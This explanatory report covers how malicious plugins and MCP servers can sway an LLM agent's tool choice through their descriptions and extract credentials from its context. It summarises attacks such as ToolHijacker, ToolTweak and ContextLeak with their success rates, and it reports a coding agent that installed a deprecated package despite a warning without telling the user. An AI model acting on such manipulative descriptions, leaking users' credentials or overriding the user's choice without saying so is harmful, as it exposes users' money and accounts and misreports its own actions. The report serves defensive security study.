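# Malicious plugins, user credentials and lost confirmation steps in LLM agents

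## How a language model calls a plugin and where credentials enter

An LLM agent uses a large language model (LLM) to choose actions and carries them out through software, much of which belongs to other companies. A plugin is a third-party service that the model can call, for instance to search for flights, read a calendar or place an order. The term includes ChatGPT plugins, GPT Actions, apps and MCP servers, which all work in much the same way.

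Some plugins may be malicious, meaning that the operator uses the data or access the plugin receives against the user, either from the start or after a later change. Credentials, the most valuable data such an operator can receive, give their holder access or spending power. Examples are passwords and card numbers. In many agents the model picks the plugin and writes the request, so it can send a credential outside the conversation in a message the user never sees.

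When OpenAI announced the first ChatGPT plugins in March 2023, it reported in *ChatGPT plugins* that its red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had found ways for plugins without safeguards to misuse the information they received. The testers also got plugins to perform prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it in order to make the model act against its user's wishes. This can work because an agent receives both its instructions and the material it reads as text. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, write that agents "unavoidably conflate instructions and data".

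### One request from start to finish

A language model can only produce text, so another program has to act on what it writes. Every plugin call therefore involves at least the model, the platform's software that sends the request, and the plugin's server. In *LLM Platform Security*, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023) studied 268 plugins from OpenAI's store and described the steps in a call as OpenAI documented them.

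When a user installs a plugin, the platform loads the plugin's description into the model's context. The plugin's author writes this description to tell the model what the plugin does and when to use it. The context is everything the model can read when it decides what to do: its instructions, the conversation, the plugin descriptions and the results of earlier calls. The platform also loads a list of endpoints, the addresses on the plugin's server that accept requests. Users did not normally see the description or the endpoints. A developer's question on OpenAI's forum, *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, quotes documentation from the time saying that OpenAI would insert the description in a message "invisible to end users".

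Next the user asks for something. The model uses the plugin descriptions to decide whether the request needs a plugin and, if several would work, which one to use. This decision is called plugin selection. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request with a function name and arguments. Arguments are values that the model fills in, such as a date, an address or a card number. The platform sends the call to the plugin's server, which the plugin's developer owns or controls. The server processes the call and returns a response, which the model uses to write an answer for the user.

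In this design, the user has no direct contact with the plugin apart from an occasional login. The user sees the model's report of the exchange, which may leave out what the request contained. Iqbal and colleagues note that the model could also add data to the request from outside the prompt, such as the user's country and state.

### What Kayak wrote and what the model read

A developer building a plugin in 2023 needed a REST API, a web interface through which a client sends HTTP requests, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it, to addresses on a server called endpoints. The developer then wrote a manifest describing the plugin and an API specification listing the endpoints and the data each one expected. Kayak, a travel search company, was among OpenAI's first partners, and Iqbal and colleagues reproduce a simplified version of its two documents from 6 June 2023.

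| Document | Field | Kayak's entry | Main reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | `name_for_human` | KAYAK | User |
| Manifest | `name_for_model` | KAYAK | Model |
| Manifest | `description_for_human` | "Search flights, stays & rental cars", or get ideas for a given budget | User |
| Manifest | `description_for_model` | The same sentence | Model |
| Manifest | `auth` | The type of login | Platform |
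| Manifest | `api` | The address of the API specification | Platform |
| API specification | Path and method | `/search/flight`, POST | Platform and model |
| API specification | `summary` | "Search flights on a flight route for certain dates" | Model |
| API specification | `origin` | A string: where the flight starts, approximated if missing | Model |

Kayak wrote every entry that the model relied on in the right-hand half of this exchange, and the model had no other description of what the service did. It matched the user's request against `description_for_model`, found the endpoint by its `summary`, and used the schema (the list of expected values with their types) to determine what it had to fill in.

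The plugin format had separate descriptions for users and the model, which could differ. Kayak used the same sentence for both, while OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list used different but harmless ones. In the schema, the short description of the `origin` entry specifies what the model should write and what happens if it writes nothing. A booking service could add a card number to its schema in the same way, with a type and a line of explanation.

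### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers

OpenAI gave its first users access to plugins in March 2023. It later turned them into Actions, which kept a similar structure inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose. In November 2024 Anthropic proposed the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to plugins. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin et al., 2025) lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the hundreds of firms that announced support for it. OpenAI presented apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025 and opened a directory for them that December (Arora, 2025, *ChatGPT Is Getting Its Own App Store As OpenAI Invites Developers*). It added plugins to Codex, its coding agent, in March 2026 (OpenAI, *Plugin UI changelog*). According to the software vendor Alpic, OpenAI then merged the ChatGPT apps and Codex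 plugins into one directory and went back to the name "Plugins".

The word "plugin" now means something broader than it did in 2023. According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin can combine skills, which are written instructions for a kind of task, with apps that connect to outside services, and ChatGPT automatically uses installed plugins when they are relevant. OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for custom GPTs. According to Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026), their Actions will often need rebuilding as supported connectors or MCP servers. Travel is still a typical use for plugins. The Free Press Journal's *5 Free ChatGPT Plugins You Need To Try Today* recommends one from the Indian company MakeMyTrip that searches for flights, hotels and cabs in the chat.

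An MCP call follows much the same steps as a plugin call did in 2023. A client program inside the agent sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tools, each with a name, a description and an `inputSchema`. The first edition, Model Context Protocol (2024), defined a tool by these three fields. The July 2026 edition, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps them and adds optional ones. Once the model selects a tool, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments. The 2026 edition describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them automatically. It recommends that a person be able to refuse a call but leaves the design of any confirmation step to the application.

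Plugin authors can now give the model instructions in more places. According to the OpenAI changelog, ChatGPT has also read general instructions from an MCP server at the start of a connection since May 2026. A server may later change its list of tools. It may also answer a call by asking for more input before completing the task. The specification's example is a form that requests the user's GitHub username.

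Longer tasks take several calls, and the model carries values from one to the next. In the Model Context Protocol specification's shop example, one call creates a basket and returns an identifier, which the model copies into the next call to add an item. If the server has no login, that identifier works as a bearer token, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. So even a non-malicious plugin can put a small credential into the context, and the model has to copy it into later calls to complete the purchase.

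### Credentials and three ways to reach them

Credentials differ in what a thief can do with them and for how long. With a password, a thief can log in to an account until the owner changes it, and perhaps to other accounts that share the password. An API key is a long string that a program sends to identify itself to a service. Such services often bill by use, so a thief can run up charges with a stolen key. Services issue access tokens after a login, usually with an expiry date and a limited set of permissions. A private key is a secret number used to prove identity by signing messages. A thief can use one to log in to a server or move cryptocurrency, and the owner generally cannot reverse a completed transfer. Card details (the number, expiry date and security code) are enough to pay in many online shops.

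A malicious plugin can get at these in three ways.

The model can write a credential into a tool call as an argument if the credential is in its context, which happens when the user types it or the agent opens a file or email that contains it. OpenAI tells people who build websites with ChatGPT to keep their API keys out of chats. The MCP specification describes a feature that copies chosen arguments into the header of a web request, and warns that server developers should not use it for passwords, API keys or tokens because intermediaries on the network can read the header. The warning implies that some tools take such values as arguments. Following it protects the credentials only from third parties on the way, since the plugin still receives them.

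The user can also grant access by logging in. During installation, ChatGPT may ask the user to select "Connect" and sign in to an account with the service. Many services use OAuth for this, a standard that grants limited access without handing over the password. The model then doesn't need to see a secret, but a malicious operator can still use the account within the permissions the user approved.

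The last way a plugin can get credentials is from a file on the machine where it runs. Some plugins are programs on the user's own computer. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the host, which is the application the user works with, launches a local MCP server as a subprocess. OpenAI also allows plugins with local MCP apps in its desktop application. Unless something confines it, a subprocess generally runs with the rights of the user who started it, so it can open the same files as that user, including private keys and the configuration files where developers keep API keys. It can do this as soon as it starts, before the model has selected anything, and a check on tool calls would not catch it.

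### The flight booking and the five premises

Suppose a traveller asks her agent to book a flight from Lisbon to Oslo. Earlier in the conversation she typed in her card number to pay for a hotel, so the number is still in the context. She has installed two plugins that offer flight booking. Both descriptions advertise cheap fares, and both schemas have fields for a name, a route, a date and card details. The legitimate plugin charges the card and returns a ticket. The malicious one may do the same, so the model's report to the traveller looks no different, but the plugin's operator keeps a copy of the card details.

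*Plugins*, OpenAI's current guidelines for developers, bars plugins from collecting payment card data, passwords or API keys. It also limits commerce to physical goods and, except in a trial with selected partners, requires buyers to pay on the seller's own website. The example therefore describes a plugin that breaks these rules, or an agent connected to MCP servers that no such rules cover.

A simple ban on sending sensitive data to unfamiliar recipients would not solve the problem either, because it would block some legitimate requests. Michael and Roesner consider a policy that lets passport information go only to recognised airlines, and observe that it fails a user who wants to book through a small specialist agency. Similarly, the traveller wants her card number to reach the right company, even if she has never dealt with it.

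The argument that agents of this kind put credentials at risk has five premises:

1. The model chooses which plugin to call.
2. The model bases that choice on text that the plugin's author wrote.
3. The model fills in the request from a context that may hold credentials.
4. Neither the interface nor the platform limits what the recipient does with the data.
5. No person checks the request in time to stop it.

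If all five hold for the traveller's agent, the operator of the malicious plugin can get her card details without anyone asking her whether to send them, and can then spend her money.

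## How the model chooses a plugin and how its author can sway the choice

The traveller who wants to fly from Lisbon to Oslo has installed two plugins that could book her ticket, and the model decides which one receives her request. When an agent has only a few plugins, the model can read and compare all their descriptions. A catalogue of thousands of plugins is too long for that, so the agent has to shorten the list before the model sees it.

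### Retrieval and selection

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, divide the choice of a plugin into two stages, retrieval and selection. During retrieval, a program called a retriever searches the catalogue for plugins that seem relevant to the request. It turns the request and each plugin's description into vectors, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It then calculates how close each plugin's vector is to that of the request, for example from the angle between them, and keeps the closest few. Shi and colleagues usually kept five. During selection, the agent gives the model the request and these five descriptions, and the model outputs the name of one plugin.

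The retriever only compares texts, so a description that resembles the way people ask for flights will score well even if the plugin has never booked one. The model can analyze the description in much more depth, but it is still relying on text that the plugin's author wrote.

A plugin has to pass both stages, so the probability that the model chooses it is the probability that the retriever finds it multiplied by the probability that the model then prefers it to the others on the shortlist. Shi and colleagues measured both stages using ToolHijacker, an attack that adds a malicious plugin to a catalogue and writes its description in two parts, one for each stage. They tested the parts separately on one task, with OpenAI's GPT-4o making the choice. With only the retrieval part, the plugin always reached the shortlist, but the model chose it for only 5% of requests. With only the selection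 part, the plugin reached the shortlist for 65% of requests and the model chose it for 63%, or nearly every time it was shortlisted. With both parts, it always reached the shortlist and the model chose it for 99% of requests. In another version of the attack, the selection part alone got the plugin onto the shortlist for 99% of requests, but the model chose it for only 16%, so text written to sway the model's choice may still depend on the rest of the description.

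### What it means for a model to trust a plugin

According to *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the model's choice depends almost entirely on a plugin's name, description and schema, all of which are unverified text. The model cannot inspect the code that handles the request, which runs on the operator's server, and after a call it sees only the message that comes back. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) points out that a malicious plugin can therefore do everything an honest one does and carry out harmful actions as well.

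Here, a model "trusts" a plugin when it acts on the author's description of the plugin without independent evidence that the description is true and complete. The term refers only to the model's behavior. Independent evidence has to come from a source the author does not control, such as a platform's confirmation of which company runs the server or a record of complaints from earlier customers.

Suppose a travel agency describes its booking plugin accurately but, through carelessness rather than malice, stores customers' card numbers in an unprotected file, and a thief copies them. The model still trusted the plugin, because it sent the card number without any evidence of how the agency would look after it. The definition therefore requires a complete account as well as a true one, since a check for false statements would have found nothing wrong with the agency's description.

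A perfect copy of an honest plugin is a harder case. An attacker could copy an airline's plugin word for word, including its name and schema, and sell real tickets through it while keeping the card numbers. The model would then have two identical entries to choose from. It is hard even to call the copied description false, since the copy does book flights. The plugins differ in who runs the server, but the attacker can also copy a sentence about ownership, so the model has to trust whichever entry it picks without being able to verify the operator from the text.

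The model may not choose evenly between two such entries. When Sneh and colleagues offered models two identical tools whose names differed only in a final "1" or "2", the models chose them at very different rates. In early tests, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was also much more likely to choose whichever tool came first in the list, so the researchers shuffled the order in their main experiments.

A model also has some information that the plugin's author did not write. Its training data probably contains a lot about large airlines and travel companies, which could help it avoid an unknown seller. But the model links this knowledge to a company's name, and anyone can put that name in a plugin's description unless the catalogue checks who is using it.

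### How much a rewritten description changes the choice

Researchers have measured how far a plugin's author can shift the model's choice by changing only the plugin's text. ToolTweak offers the cleanest comparison because all the competing services in it could do the job. Sneh and colleagues took ten tasks, such as forecasting the weather or checking an email address, and found five real services for each. They then gave six models 100 requests per task. An even choice would give each service 20% of the requests, and the average was close to that before any text was changed.

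The researchers then had a language model rewrite the name and description of one service several times and recorded the highest share of requests the service received. For comparison, they added a fixed, human-written passage of praise to the original text. They also tested a defence in which the model first reworded all the descriptions in neutral language. The table gives the percentage of requests that went to the target service.

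| Model | Original text | ToolTweak | Fixed passage of praise | ToolTweak after neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 63.3 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9 | 50.7 | 89.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9 | 48.7 | 56.1 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9 | 45.9 | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 34.0 | 38.1 | 27.2 |

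The fixed passage did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models, even though ToolTweak's figures are the best of up to ten drafts and so benefit a little from luck. An author who wants more requests may therefore need only ordinary advertising praise rather than a special technique. Neutral rewording removed most of the effect of the fixed passage, which then won between 20.4% and 37.5% of requests. The rewording worked less well against ToolTweak, especially on GPT-OSS.

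In the main experiment, the attacker could see the competing descriptions, a sample of user requests and statistics on how often models chose each service. A legitimate seller in a plugin store might have much of this information. When the attacker could not see the requests or the competing services, models still chose the attacker's service for around 60% of requests, compared with around 80% when the attacker had all the information. Sneh and colleagues compare the milder forms of this behaviour to search engine optimisation, where companies adjust their web pages to appear higher in search results. Some plugin authors are paid by use, so they have a reason to do this even if they don't intend to misuse anyone's data.

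ToolHijacker assumes a less informed attacker, who cannot see the catalogue, the retriever or the model and cannot send them test requests. Shi and colleagues therefore prepared the malicious descriptions on their own system. They then tested the descriptions on eight models and two catalogues, one with 199 entries drawn from OpenAI's plugins and one with 9,650 from RapidAPI, an online marketplace for web services. Each catalogue had seven target tasks, each phrased 100 ways.

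Before the attack, GPT-4o picked a suitable tool for every request in the smaller catalogue and for 98.14% in the larger one. After the researchers added a single malicious entry, GPT-4o chose it for 96.43% of requests in the smaller catalogue and 85.14% in the larger one. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant model, but the attack still succeeded against it at least 70% of the time. Seven earlier methods had success rates between 0.43% and 37.29% against GPT-4o on the smaller catalogue. The gap was much smaller on the larger catalogue, where the best earlier method reached 80%. Shi and colleagues attribute the weak results of the five hand-written methods on the smaller catalogue to retrieval, since commands aimed at the model bear little resemblance to a user's request.

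These success rates may be somewhat higher than they would be for a real agent. The prompt in the ToolHijacker experiments required the model to choose exactly one tool, so it could not refuse or ask the user. The descriptions were also easy to spot because they contained explicit commands to choose the tool. When Dai and colleagues checked them with a detector based on a language model, it flagged 85.3% of them.

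Dai and colleagues tried to write descriptions that would get a malicious tool chosen without looking suspicious. They gave the agent 10 or 20 tools and allowed it to choose none. On tools collected from real MCP platforms, the agent chose the malicious tool 88.65% of the time with 10 tools and 80.14% with 20. The agent used Llama 3.3 70B, the same model they had used to prepare the descriptions. Four earlier methods succeeded between 43.26% and 75.17% of the time with 10 tools. On four models not used in the preparation, the new descriptions succeeded 81.91% of the time on average, with a high of 92.13% on OpenAI's GPT-5. When three honest tools could do the job, the agent still chose the malicious one 75.88% of the time.

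The older attack, ToolHijacker, also still worked on newer models. GPT-5 chose the tools with its descriptions 80.85% of the time with the tools from MCP platforms, and 88.65% with another set. That is a higher rate than on the Llama model for which Dai and colleagues had prepared the descriptions.

People had trouble recognising the new descriptions as malicious. Dai and colleagues asked participants to rank six descriptions from 1 (most suspicious) to 6 (least suspicious). The honest description had an average rank of 4.03, the new malicious one 4.00 and ToolHijacker's 2.68. None of the five automated detectors flagged more than 4.25% of the new descriptions. A user who reads such a description before approving a call would probably notice nothing unusual.

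These results are good evidence that plugin authors can sway the choice through text alone, at least on test catalogues. They do not measure how often anyone does so in a live store with harmful intent. ToolHijacker is also the only one of these attacks tested with a retriever, so the results for the other two apply only when the plugin is already among those presented to the model. An attacker must first get a plugin listed, which may not be difficult. *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, from the security vendor OX Security, reports that in the company's own test, 9 of 11 MCP registries (the public lists where people look for servers) accepted a malicious test entry.

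### Copies and lookalikes in OpenAI's first store

In June 2023, Iqbal and colleagues found two listings for a plugin called Upskillr and two for one called Scraper in OpenAI's plugin store. Within each pair, the names, manifests and API specifications were identical, but the developers were different. One Upskillr listing led to servers at upskillr.ai, whose business matched what the plugin offered, and the other led to bestviewsreviews.com. When the researchers tried the second one, its server did not respond. They could not establish whether its operator had any malicious intent.

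A user who installs a duplicate plugin by mistake sends her requests to a company she did not mean to deal with, even if its operator means no harm. A malicious operator could use a duplicate to collect logins intended for the original.

A catalogue can easily reject exact duplicates. In the ToolTweak experiments, Google's Gemini sometimes rewrote the tool descriptions. After failing to raise its target's share of selections, it copied the names of competing tools, but the software rejected these attempts because it did not allow two tools with the same name. Such a rule does not catch a similar name or a copy in a different catalogue.

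A plugin can also take another's requests without copying it. Iqbal and colleagues installed one plugin from Tira, an Indian beauty retailer, and another from Jio, which let users shop at several stores, including Tira. When they asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio's plugin. A plugin called Lexi Shopper, which recommended Amazon products and named Amazon in its description, received requests even when the user had asked ChatGPT not to use any third-party service. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for all travel questions. ChatGPT did so without asking which plugin the user preferred, although plugins from Trip.com and Klook were also available.

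Iqbal and colleagues identified 12 plugins that could take requests meant for another plugin and 14 that could take requests on a whole topic. They stress that such risks may come from bugs or poor practice rather than bad intentions. Expedia, for example, had an obvious commercial reason to want travel requests. Whatever the motive, the wording of a plugin's description could outweigh even a traveller's stated preference, as it seems to have done with Tira.

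### Abandoned servers and mistakes without an attacker

Models also choose badly when nobody is trying to mislead them. Dai and colleagues report that models picked the correct tool 81.7% of the time when choosing from 10, but only 62.5% when choosing from 40. A model with a large collection of plugins may therefore send data to the wrong one even if every description is honest.

Glow Labs, the research group of the security company Glow, examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found coding agents installing or suggesting MCP servers that their maintainers had abandoned. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* describes a case in which a developer asked for a GitHub server without naming a package. The agent passed over the server that GitHub maintains and chose an old example that Anthropic had published. The page for that example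 carries a notice that it will receive no more security updates.

Glow Labs looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested an abandoned server. In 98% of these sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the old server's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. Because the sample included only sessions with this mistake, the figures don't show how often agents make it. Glow Labs found the pattern in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Cowork and Claude chat, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

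These cases support the premise that the model chooses the plugin but do not fit the premise that it bases the choice on the author's text. The agent seems to have settled on a name before it read any current description. An honest author's warning in the description cannot prevent the mistake if the model never reads it. In one session the agent looked up the package and received a notice that it was deprecated, meaning its maintainers advised against further use. It installed the package anyway and did not tell the user. Better evidence about a plugin will help only if the agent's software or its model acts on it.

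Some of the old servers are unsafe, though none are malicious. Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities, the worst in a server that lets an agent operate a web browser. Through a prompt injection, an attacker could use that server to run any command on the developer's machine, which may store private keys and API keys. Glow Labs had not seen anyone exploit the flaws. The maintainers replied that they had archived the server in May 2025 and would not fix it.

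People and programs have downloaded the deprecated packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, according to Glow Labs. That total does not show how many of the downloads agents chose, but it does show that the old names are still widely used. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, expects agents to keep installing the packages for as long as the models' training includes their names, and he thinks retraining the models would cost too much to be a likely solution. Companies can have a similar problem with their own connectors. The Agentic AI Foundation warns that after a year and a half of adding connectors, an organisation may have a mixture of old and new ones, and its agents cannot tell which are current.

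### Installing, enabling and selecting

Users install plugins themselves, but installation is only one of several decisions that determine which plugin handles a request. Installing a plugin adds it to the user's account or machine, enabling it makes it available in a conversation, and selecting it means sending it a particular request. In the 2023 version of ChatGPT, the user installed and enabled plugins, and the model selected among them.

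The traveller has installed two plugins that can book flights, but this does not settle which of them gets her card number. If she had installed only one, she would in effect have chosen the company herself, and the model would only have decided whether to call it. Iqbal and colleagues had likewise enabled all their travel plugins themselves before ChatGPT sent their questions to Expedia.

A user installing a plugin also has limited evidence of what it does. Like the model, she relies on a description by the plugin's author, and in 2023 the description she saw could differ from the one the model received. Dai and colleagues note that an attacker can also update a previously harmless tool after installation without explicitly notifying its users.

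The objection is even weaker when the model can choose from a catalogue the user has never reviewed, as with the coding agents in the Glow Labs study. A developer who asks for "a GitHub MCP" leaves the model to pick a package from npm, a public registry where anyone can publish software. The developer may approve the installation without comparing the packages.

With other services, the user makes one decision to install, and the agent can then choose from a whole catalogue of tools. The AgentBodega entry in *merge upstream/main, keep pqc-tools entry in security*, a copy of a public list of MCP servers, advertises a live catalogue of 65 tools that an agent can pay to use. Sneh and colleagues mention Composio as a commercial platform that sells access to a much larger database of tools.

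ChatGPT gives the user more control than this, because the model automatically uses only plugins she has already installed. Some business products restrict the choice further. aicentral's *MCP Moves From Protocol to Production* reports that Salesforce's Agentforce, a product for running agents in companies, lets administrators set an allowlist of the MCP servers and tools their organisation can use, so the model can select only from those.

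## How a credential reaches a malicious plugin

Once the model has chosen a plugin to book the traveller's flight, it has to fill in the fields that the plugin's author defined.

### How the model fills in the arguments

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, describe this step as a mapping in which the model matches items from the user's request to the fields in the schema, following any format rules. Any text in the context can affect the result. The study also found that an attacker who controls a plugin's description can influence the values the model writes.

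The traveller gave her card number to pay for a hotel, but a model booking the flight can reasonably assume she wants to use the same card.

A field can also collect far more than one value. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a plugin specified to receive the user's entire query when a few keywords would do. If a field collects the whole conversation, it will include any password the user typed earlier, even if the plugin has no password field.

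Broad fields are common. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) reports that 738 of 1,568 custom GPTs with external services collected users' queries. Many services have a good reason, since a search engine or a translator cannot work without the user's text. The figure therefore indicates how many of these GPTs could receive a credential contained in a query, but it is weak evidence of misuse. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) looked specifically for unnecessary collection and reports that 29.27% of the Actions it examined collected more sensitive data than they should, mostly at lesser-known services.

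A plugin's author can give a plausible reason for an unnecessary field. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes a restaurant-booking plugin that asks for health information, supposedly to prevent allergic reactions. A filter that blocks irrelevant fields would have to determine whether a diner's allergies are relevant to a table reservation, and for some diners they are. *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with checking arguments before the agent sends them, because honest plugins often need information from the context and a strict filter would stop them from working.

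### Credentials that the user never typed

The traveller typed her card number herself, but an agent can also bring credentials into its context while it works. In one test task from *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), the agent finds a card's number, expiry date and security code in a file called `user_info.json`. The attack succeeds if the agent then enters these details in a fraudulent payment form.

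Some agents also remember credentials from earlier tasks. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied MultiOn, an agent that used the web for its users and let them give it their card details. The details could stay in its long-term memory well after a purchase, and users could not see what that memory contained.

Programs can put credentials into the context by accident. Many agents give the model whatever a program prints, so that the model can check whether the program worked. Developers often print internal values while debugging. If one of those values is an API key and the developer forgets to remove the print statement, the key enters the context every time the program runs.

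Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for such mistakes in skills, which often include programs as well as written instructions. They found 1,708 security issues in 520 skills, and this kind of logging accounted for 73.5% of them. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) repeated the search on another registry, ClawHub, and shows how hard the leaks are to count. An automated query flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of them, signs of a credential appeared close to the line that printed something, but only 22 of these printed a real secret, while the rest printed harmless values such as the name of a credential or a partly hidden preview. A random sample of 100 from the 2,075 less clear cases contained six more leaks, which suggests about 125 in that group.

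Once a program prints a key into the context, the key is available for every later tool call in the session, including calls to plugins unrelated to that program.

### Requests for credentials in OpenAI's first store

In their 2023 study of OpenAI's plugin store, which found the duplicate listings for Upskillr and Scraper, Iqbal and colleagues also examined what data plugins requested. Between 6 June and 31 July 2023, they downloaded the manifests, API specifications and privacy policies of 268 plugins. They read the manifests and specifications by hand and noted what each plugin offered, whether it required a linked account and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it in ChatGPT and tried the suspect function.

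Two plugins, ChatSSHPlug and AutoInfra1, managed servers through SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote computer. ChatSSHPlug asked users to share their password or private key. AutoInfra1 asked them to add its own public key to the list of keys their server accepted, and then to give it the server's address. Either developer could then log in and take full control of the user's server. Iqbal and colleagues point out that an attacker who breaks into a trustworthy developer's systems could also obtain the users' credentials.

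PDF Exporter received credentials without asking for them. It turned ChatGPT conversations into PDF files, so it needed their text. When the researchers tried it on a chat that contained credentials, ChatGPT sent them to the plugin with the rest of the conversation. According to its privacy policy, the plugin did not collect, store or share personal information, but the researchers saw nothing in its specification that would remove such information. A similar plugin, Reflect Notes, claimed to encrypt users' data end to end, but it received the conversation unencrypted.

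The PDF Exporter test is direct evidence that a model can copy a credential into an argument just because a field calls for the text around it, but the test was only one exchange with a model from 2023.

Iqbal and colleagues looked for the potential for an attack, not for intent, so none of this shows that a developer stole anything. They counted 2 plugins that could help an attacker take over a user's machine, 27 that could help an attacker take over a user's account and 35 that could harvest user data. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues posed no security risk to the platform. The researchers answered that the issues put users, plugins and the platform at risk.

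Credential requests continued after plugins became Actions. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined 4,592 Actions and found several that collected sensitive information such as passwords, although OpenAI explicitly prohibited this. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and only 5.8% clearly disclosed what they collected.

### ContextLeak and its three conditions

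PDF Exporter received the conversation because the user wanted a copy of it. Jia and colleagues studied whether a malicious plugin can get the same material when the user wants something unrelated. They set out three conditions for this:

1. The agent selects the malicious plugin.
2. The agent passes its context to the plugin as arguments.
3. The plugin's code sends those arguments to the attacker.

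Earlier attacks such as ToolHijacker focused on getting a plugin selected and did not control what the agent then sent it. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write plugin names and descriptions that would do both. They tested its drafts on simulated users, each with a request, a short conversation and three to five legitimate plugins. A draft scored zero if the agent did not choose the malicious plugin. If the agent chose it, the draft scored between one and two points, depending on how closely the arguments the agent sent matched the context. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring kinds of text more likely in later drafts.

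The researchers used 800 simulated users for training and 200 others for the main test. They used a similarity score to measure how much of the text reached the malicious tool. To calculate it, they divided the number of edits needed to turn the arguments into the original text by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1, so a perfect copy scores 1. For the list of installed tools, they measured the share of tool names that the arguments revealed. The table shows how often agents chose the malicious tool and, when they did, how much it received.

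| Agent's model | Request: chosen | Request: similarity | History: chosen | History: similarity | Tool list: chosen | Tool list: share revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 92% | 0.99 | 89% | 0.85 | 86% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60% | 0.98 | 65% | 0.90 | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 81% | 0.91 | 65% | 0.94 | 66% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 0.95 | 67% | 0.91 | 85% | 84% |

The attack was trained only against Qwen-3-8B, so OpenAI's models were less likely to choose the malicious tool. But once they had chosen it, they usually copied the conversation history more faithfully than Qwen did. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger models are more vulnerable because they are better at following a tool's description and supplying the information it requires.

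Getting an agent to select a plugin does not guarantee that the plugin receives the context. When the researchers adapted ToolHijacker to this task, the Qwen agent chose ToolHijacker's tool for 83% of users in the history test, almost as often as it chose ContextLeak's. But the history that ToolHijacker's tool received had a similarity of only 0.54 to the original, compared with 0.85 for ContextLeak's.

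Another test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent had 20 tools to choose from, and the attack had not been trained against any Claude model. Claude Code chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, and the average similarity in those cases was 0.77. This was the most realistic of the tests. Its selection rate is far below those in the table, but a plugin that receives about one in five requests can still collect a lot of data.

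Four automated detectors, including one built for MCP tools, missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions. These descriptions contained no overt commands and read like normal documentation.

The experiments covered requests, conversation histories and lists of tools, but not passwords, keys or card numbers, so any conclusion about credentials is an inference. The inference is fairly natural because a faithful copy of a conversation includes any password in it, as happened with PDF Exporter. But a model may have learned to leave out or mask text that looks like a secret. The similarity score also does not measure whether a particular string was copied correctly. An argument could match 85% of a conversation and omit the one line with the password, or include a card number with a wrong digit.

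The agent usually called only the malicious tool, so the results provide little evidence about credentials that enter the context from an earlier plugin's response.

Jia and colleagues did not test the third condition either. Their tool's code was a harmless placeholder, and they relied on earlier work for the claim that a tool can forward what it receives. This condition needs no proof for a plugin that runs on its operator's own server, because the operator has the data as soon as the request arrives. The condition matters more for a plugin that runs on the user's computer and has to send the data out over the network.

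### Multiplying the three probabilities

The three conditions give a simple way to estimate the risk of one request. Let *s* be the probability that the agent selects the malicious plugin, *a* the probability that it then includes the credential in the arguments, and *f* the probability that the operator then receives it. The probability that the operator gets the credential is

*P* = *s* × *a* × *f*

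The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation and do not come from any experiment.

| Situation | *s* | *a* | *f* | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally attractive flight plugins, card number in the context | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 |
| The model usually prefers the legitimate plugin | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.08 |
| No card number in the context | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A local plugin with no way to send data out | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

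Keeping credentials out of the context protects the user even when a persuasive description leads the model to choose a malicious plugin, because the model has no credential to copy. Better plugin selection lowers the risk of a leak but does not eliminate it.

The value of *a* stays zero only while the card number is absent from the context. If a tool has a required card field and the model has no card number, it may ask the traveller for the number or look in her files. An MCP server can also respond to a call by asking for more input. If she answers with the number, it enters the context.

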